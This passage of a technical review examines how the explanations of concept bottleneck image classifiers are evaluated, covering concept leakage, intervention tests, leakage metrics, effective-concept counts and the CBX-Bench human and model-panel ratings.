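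The experiment would need one group that sees no explanation. If the class names are hidden, it would also need a group that sees only the class-naming baseline. People, like a simulator, can use leaked labels, so a method may help them simply by naming the classes.

The number of participants an experiment needs depends on the size of the difference it should detect. An 80 per cent chance of detecting the sparse autoencoder's gain of 0.116 over no explanation would take about 14 people per group. With visible class names, its lead over the other concept methods was only 0.013 to 0.018, and the same chance of detecting a difference of 0.015 would take about 800 people per group. Both estimates assume that each person predicts 20 answers, about 65 per cent of them correctly, and that people differ only by chance. Real people differ in ability, so both numbers are minimums. An affordable experiment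 could therefore test whether the explanations help people at all, but probably couldn't confirm the order of the best methods.

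## Judging the explanations of concept bottleneck models

Concept bottleneck models need a faithfulness test even though their last step, usually a weighted sum, computes the output from the concept scores alone. The score labelled "bone spur" may also carry information about something else, and the last step can use that information without the reader knowing. Researchers call this leakage.

### A score with a second meaning

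Suppose the designers of the wolf classifier rebuild it as a bottleneck with a single concept, "grey fur", and every wolf and husky in their photographs has grey fur. The model gives "grey fur" a score of 0.9 when the animal stands on snow and 0.6 when it stands on grass, and it classifies the animal as a wolf when the score is above 0.75. The explanation "grey fur: 0.9, therefore wolf" describes the calculation correctly but doesn't show that the model still relies on snow.

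Training can produce such a model because it usually minimises a sum,

λ × (error on the concepts) + (error on the output),

where λ sets how much the concepts count. Lowering a score from 0.9 to 0.6 costs little in the first term, since both values mean "present", and it gains a lot in the second.

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) describes a medical case in which a model recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not among the concepts, so the model may learn to encode signs of spread in the score for tumour grade. A doctor who corrects the grade would then also change the information about spread that the model uses to recommend treatment.

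One remedy is a hard bottleneck, which rounds each score to present or absent before the last step (*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, 2025). Rounding turns both 0.9 and 0.6 into 1, so the wolf model can no longer use the difference between them to detect the snow. Rounding doesn't guarantee that the concept's name is right, though. If most of the grey animals in a dataset stood on snow, a snow detector would get most of the "grey fur" labels right. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) point out that only the last step of a bottleneck can be inspected, and that the part that predicts the concepts is still a black box.

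### Task accuracy and concept accuracy

Task accuracy, the share of correct final answers, can't reveal leakage, and leakage often raises it. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) compares two bottlenecks trained on the CUB bird photographs with only 22 concepts. One predicted the species from those concepts alone and was right in 47.6 per cent of cases. The other also had 500 values with no assigned meaning, which could carry any information, and was right in 73.3 per cent.

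Concept accuracy, which compares the concept scores with human labels, was almost the same for the strict model (93.9) and the leaky one (93.7). Guessing would score 50. In the wolf example, concept accuracy is 100 per cent because every animal has grey fur and every score is above 0.5.

Parisini and colleagues looked for pairs of models with nearly identical accuracies but different amounts of leakage. In the most extreme pair, trained on artificial images of 3D shapes, both models predicted every concept and output correctly. When they replaced the concept scores with the true values, one model still performed as well as those values allowed, while the other fell 67 percentage points short.

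Concept accuracy also depends on the labels. Skirzyński and colleagues examined the ten datasets that researchers use most for these models and found noisy labels in six and subjective concepts in eight. CUB, a dataset of bird photos that appears in 72 of the 123 papers they reviewed, has both problems. Even a correct score doesn't show that the model used the right part of the bird. The location metric of Aysel and colleagues tests this.

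Many recent models have no human labels. De Santis and colleagues took concepts from a sparse autoencoder and used GPT-4.1 to name them and to label which images contain them. Their model scored 90.0 on these concepts, while a rival scored 62.0 on a different set. They acknowledge that such scores show only that a model can learn its labels consistently, because nobody knows whether the labels are correct.

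### Correcting concepts by hand

Researchers call it an intervention when a user overwrites a concept score, as the radiologist in the earlier example could do with the score for a bone spur. They usually report how much accuracy improves as they correct more concepts.

The improvement alone can make a model look better than it is. If corrections raise its accuracy from 60 to 75 per cent, the gain is 15 points, but an ordinary network without concepts might have reached 80 per cent with no human help. Skirzyński and colleagues therefore subtract the ordinary network's accuracy from the model's accuracy after correction, which gives −5 points in this example.

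Interventions can also expose leakage. In the earlier set of 200 photographs, nine in ten wolves stood on snow and nine in ten huskies on grass, so the leaky bottleneck is right 90 per cent of the time. Setting every "grey fur" score to its true value of 1 makes the model classify every photograph as a wolf, and its accuracy drops to 50 per cent. This drop shows that the model was using the score for something other than fur colour.

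The absence of a drop proves much less. Parisini and colleagues describe interventions as a test that raises no false alarms but misses many cases. Their own intervention score is the accuracy that the last step could reach if trained on the true concepts, minus the accuracy after correction. It would miss the wolf model, because fur colour can't separate the two animals, so both accuracies are 50 per cent and the score is 0.

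Espinosa Zarlenga's leaky model also benefited from corrections, and more than the strict one did. Its training penalizes wrong answers given when all the concepts are set to their true values, so the model learns to respond to corrections while keeping its other sources of information.

He also applied this penalty to an ordinary network. During training he overwrote 22 of its neurons with the true concept values, but never trained those neurons to predict the concepts. Corrections then improved the network's answers too, although the neurons' own values matched the concepts only moderately (80.8 on the scale where guessing scores 50). Corrections can therefore improve a model's answers even when its uncorrected scores describe the image poorly.

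### Whether leakage is always a fault

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is benign. Lists of concepts are usually incomplete, and a model confined to an incomplete list will be inaccurate. He therefore wants the missing information to reach the output by a route that corrections to the concepts do not affect. He sees no reason to give up an accurate model with a partial explanation for a much less accurate one whose explanation is no better.

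For many users this is a sensible choice. But he also says that when the list of concepts is incomplete, even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions, and this seems wrong. The strict model's 22 concepts can't determine the species of every bird, but unlike the leaky model's concepts, they account for every answer their model gives.

He compared the five largest weights for each species to show that his leaky model uses concepts in much the same way as the strict one. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same in both models, close to the 4.5 shared by two strict models trained from different random starts. This is weak evidence about the combined effect of the remaining weights. If five named concepts each had a weight of 1 and the 500 unnamed values each had a weight of 0.05, the five largest weights would all belong to named concepts, but the unnamed weights would add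 up to 25 and those five to only 5. An explanation of such a model should at least state how much of the output came from unnamed values.

### Measuring leakage directly

Parisini and colleagues measure leakage with mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For a concept with true value c and predicted score ĉ, and a class y, their concepts-task leakage is

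CTL = max(0, [I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)] / H(y)),

where I is mutual information and H(y) is the uncertainty about the class. In the wolf example, H(y) is 1 bit. The true fur colour says nothing about the animal, so I(c; y) is 0. The score reveals whether there is snow, which reduces the uncertainty to 0.47 bits, so I(ĉ; y) is 0.53 and so is the CTL. A companion measure captures what each score reveals about the other concepts.

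On eight datasets, the CTL's correlation with the intervention score ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. The correlation for an older measure, the Oracle Impurity Score, ranged from −0.06 to 0.82, and that measure also indicated leakage in hard bottlenecks, which have none by the paper's definition. The CTL is the better measure on this evidence, but the evidence is limited because interventions miss some leakage. A correlation well below 1 could therefore reflect errors in either the CTL or the intervention score.

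The CTL also examines one concept at a time, so it would miss information that only a combination of scores reveals, as in the earlier model that answered "yes" when an odd number of concepts was present.

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) measures leakage using the concepts whose true values are least related to the class. It trains one simple classifier to predict the class from these true values and another to predict it from the model's scores for the same concepts. If the second classifier does better, that indicates leakage. In one illustration, a model encodes the name of a basketball team in the concept "young" and uses it to predict "male". In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025), Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues also estimate leaked information with trained classifiers. They found that the stability of the estimate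 depends on the kind of classifier, and they validated their measure mainly on artificial data.

All of these measures compare scores with true concept labels, so they are hard to apply to the many recent models whose concepts come from a language model.

### Counting the concepts that matter

An easier approach is to limit how many concepts a model can use. In *VLG-CBM*, Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024) proved that with enough concepts, a model can reproduce the original network's answers even if the concepts are meaningless. Suppose the network summarises an image in two numbers, z1 and z2, and two random "concepts" are 2·z1 + z2 and z1 − z2. Their sum is 3·z1, so the model's last step can recover z1, then z2, and then anything the original network could compute from them. In general, as many random concepts as there are numbers in the summary are enough.

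They therefore count the non-zero weights for each class and average over the classes. They call the result the number of effective concepts (NEC) and compare models by their accuracy at an NEC of 5. With so few concepts per class, a random layer should do badly.

The paper that introduced VLG-CBM compared it with a random concept layer at five effective concepts. On ImageNet, the random layer reached only 41.5 per cent accuracy, against 73.2 per cent for VLG-CBM. On CUB, the random layer reached 68.9 per cent, close to VLG-CBM's 75.8 and well above the 53.5 of LF-CBM, an established model whose concepts come from a language model. High accuracy at five effective concepts is therefore weak evidence that the concepts mean anything, at least on CUB.

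De Santis and colleagues found a more serious problem in 2026. When they replaced VLG-CBM's concepts with random words, the model still came close to the accuracy of an ordinary network on CUB while using only one or two concepts per prediction. This happened because VLG-CBM assigns each concept to particular classes and looks for it only in images of those classes. A concept marked as present only in pictures of cardinals is almost the same as the class "cardinal", whatever word is attached to it. When they labelled every image for every concept instead, accuracy fell sharply for both random and real concepts.

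They also object that the NEC is too restrictive for tasks with few classes. With three classes, an NEC of 5 allows at most 15 concepts, even if each class looks very different from one photograph to the next. Their alternative, the number of contributing concepts, counts how many concepts it takes to cover 95 per cent of the contributions to one class score for one image, ignoring signs. If the contributions are 4, 3, 2.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the first three cover 96 per cent, so the count is 3. They accept that this doesn't eliminate leakage either, since models that used random words as concepts still did far better than chance.

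Srivastava and colleagues tested how much a short explanation leaves out by keeping only the five largest weights for each class and counting how many predictions on CUB changed. Only 0.12 per cent of predictions changed for VLG-CBM, which was trained with an NEC of 5. For three models trained without such a limit, 49 per cent (LF-CBM), 81 per cent (LaBo) and 98 per cent (LM4CV) changed. A list of the top five concepts for those three models can look complete but omit much of what determined the prediction.

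### CBX-Bench: which explanation do people prefer?

None of these measures includes people's opinions of the explanations. *CBX-Bench* (Karadag, Oklan and colleagues, August 2026), a benchmark, collected such opinions for three models: LF-CBM, VLG-CBM and the newer CBM-Suite. It used 100 images from each of three collections (the scene collection Places365, CUB, and a 100-class part of ImageNet) and compared the models in pairs. Three pairs for each of the 300 images made 900 comparisons, and three people judged each one, for a total of 2,700 judgments.

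The annotators, mostly students, saw the image, its true class, both models' predictions and up to five top concepts from each model. They chose the more useful explanation or marked the two as equally good or equally bad. Karadag and colleagues later merged the last two answers into "tie".

| Agreement among the three annotators | Items | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All three agreed | 283 | 31.4% |
| Two agreed | 508 | 56.4% |
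| No two agreed | 109 | 12.1% |

Based on these figures, two people who judged the same item gave the same answer about half the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random among the three answers. Merging "both good" and "both bad" into one answer makes agreement look slightly higher than it was, because two people who gave these opposite judgments count as agreeing.

### A panel of five models

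To score new explanations without recruiting people, Karadag and colleagues used five small multimodal models with openly available weights (one InternVL, two Qwen and two Gemma). Unlike the simulated users in ConSim, which had to predict a classifier's answers, these models only rate what they see. Each gives an explanation a whole number from 1 to 9, and the benchmark adds up the five ratings and rescales the sum:

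q = (sum of the five ratings − 5) / 40.

Ratings of 7, 6, 8, 5 and 6 add up to 32, so q = (32 − 5)/40 = 0.675. The value of q ranges from 0, when all five ratings are 1, to 1, when all five are 9. A model's score on a dataset is the average q over the 100 images.

Rating explanations one at a time avoids the order effects found in paired comparisons. When Karadag and colleagues showed the judges two explanations together, swapping their order changed the preferred model in 17 to 33 per cent of comparisons.

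They then checked how often the panel's ratings put two explanations in the same order as people did:

| Human judgments included | Panel agrees | By chance |
|---|---|---|
| Clear preferences only | 70.7% | 50% |
| Clear preferences, all three people agreed | 83.3% | 50% |
| Preferences and ties | 56.9% | 34.9% |

The panel clearly does better than chance, but the first two figures are based on less data than you might expect from 900 items. The published percentages in the first row are consistent with 297 comparisons, which would come from the 99 images where all three pairs produced a clear preference. The 83.3 per cent figure is consistent with as few as 24 comparisons on eight images. With that few, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 64 to 93 per cent.

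Chance is also a weak baseline. If people usually preferred the same model, a rule that always ranked the three models in the same order would beat 50 per cent without using any explanation. The paper doesn't report how well such a rule would do.

The advantage of using five judges is uncertain too. When people had a clear preference, the best single judge agreed with them 63.3 per cent of the time, less than the panel, but with ties included it did slightly better than the panel (57.5 against 56.9 per cent). One likely reason is that a single judge often gives two explanations the same rating, which counts as an error when people have a clear preference, while a sum of five ratings produces fewer ties.

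Karadag and colleagues chose this panel using the same human judgments they used to report its agreement. They tried three rating scales with seven ways of scoring each (five single judges and two ways of combining them) and kept the combination of scale and scoring method that did best on clear preferences. They report no held-out data. The bias is probably small for clear preferences, because summing the five ratings gave 67.3 per cent on both of the other scales. A new set of human judgments would show how large it is, and could include models that the annotators had never seen.

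### The ranking

The benchmark adds two such models. CaBM captions the image and then classifies the caption. V2C-CBM is another recent bottleneck model that doesn't need hand-labelled concepts. Neither was available for Places365. Test accuracy is in brackets.

| Model | CUB | ImageNet, 100 classes | Places365 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaBM | 0.709 (76.9%) | 0.737 (75.1%) | – |
| VLG-CBM | 0.590 (75.8%) | 0.553 (73.2%) | 0.582 (41.9%) |
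| CBM-Suite | 0.491 (86.7%) | 0.550 (81.6%) | 0.605 (54.6%) |
| LF-CBM | 0.486 (74.3%) | 0.500 (72.0%) | 0.596 (43.7%) |
| V2C-CBM | 0.309 (83.0%) | 0.371 (84.1%) | – |

V2C-CBM is the most accurate model on ImageNet but has the lowest score, so the scores measure something other than accuracy. But several places in the ranking depend on tiny differences. VLG-CBM's lead over CBM-Suite on ImageNet is 0.13 points in a sum of five ratings, and on Places365 the first and last models are less than one point apart. The paper gives no margins of error.

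CaBM's lead is large, but it depends entirely on the panel, because the human study didn't include CaBM. Multimodal models might favour concepts drawn from fluent captions more than people do. Three of the five people who created CBX-Bench also developed CaBM, and one of them worked on CBM-Suite. The ranking may still be right, but this overlap is another reason to have people judge CaBM's explanations.

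### What a high score means

The annotators had no information about how either model worked, so their preferences measure plausibility. The judges' instructions include "concept faithfulness" but define it as whether the weights reflect "plausible discriminative importance", which a judge can only assess by deciding which concepts ought to matter. Karadag and colleagues acknowledge that a high rank doesn't prove that an explanation is fully faithful.

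Such a test cannot detect leakage. For the leaky wolf model, an annotator would see a grey wolf, the true class "wolf" and the concept "grey fur", and would have no reason to object. VLG-CBM ranks second on two of the three datasets, and its listed accuracy on CUB matches the published figure for the original version, which did almost as well with random words. The panel would presumably rate random words poorly, but not sensible words attached to the same leaky scores.

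Another problem is that CBX-Bench shows annotators only the five largest contributions, rescaled to add up to 1, so five concepts that account for a fifth of the output look the same as five that account for all of it. This matters most for models like LF-CBM, which has a listed accuracy of 74.3 per cent on CUB but reached only 53.5 per cent with five effective concepts. If CBX-Bench also showed how much of the output the five concepts leave out, annotators could take that into account.
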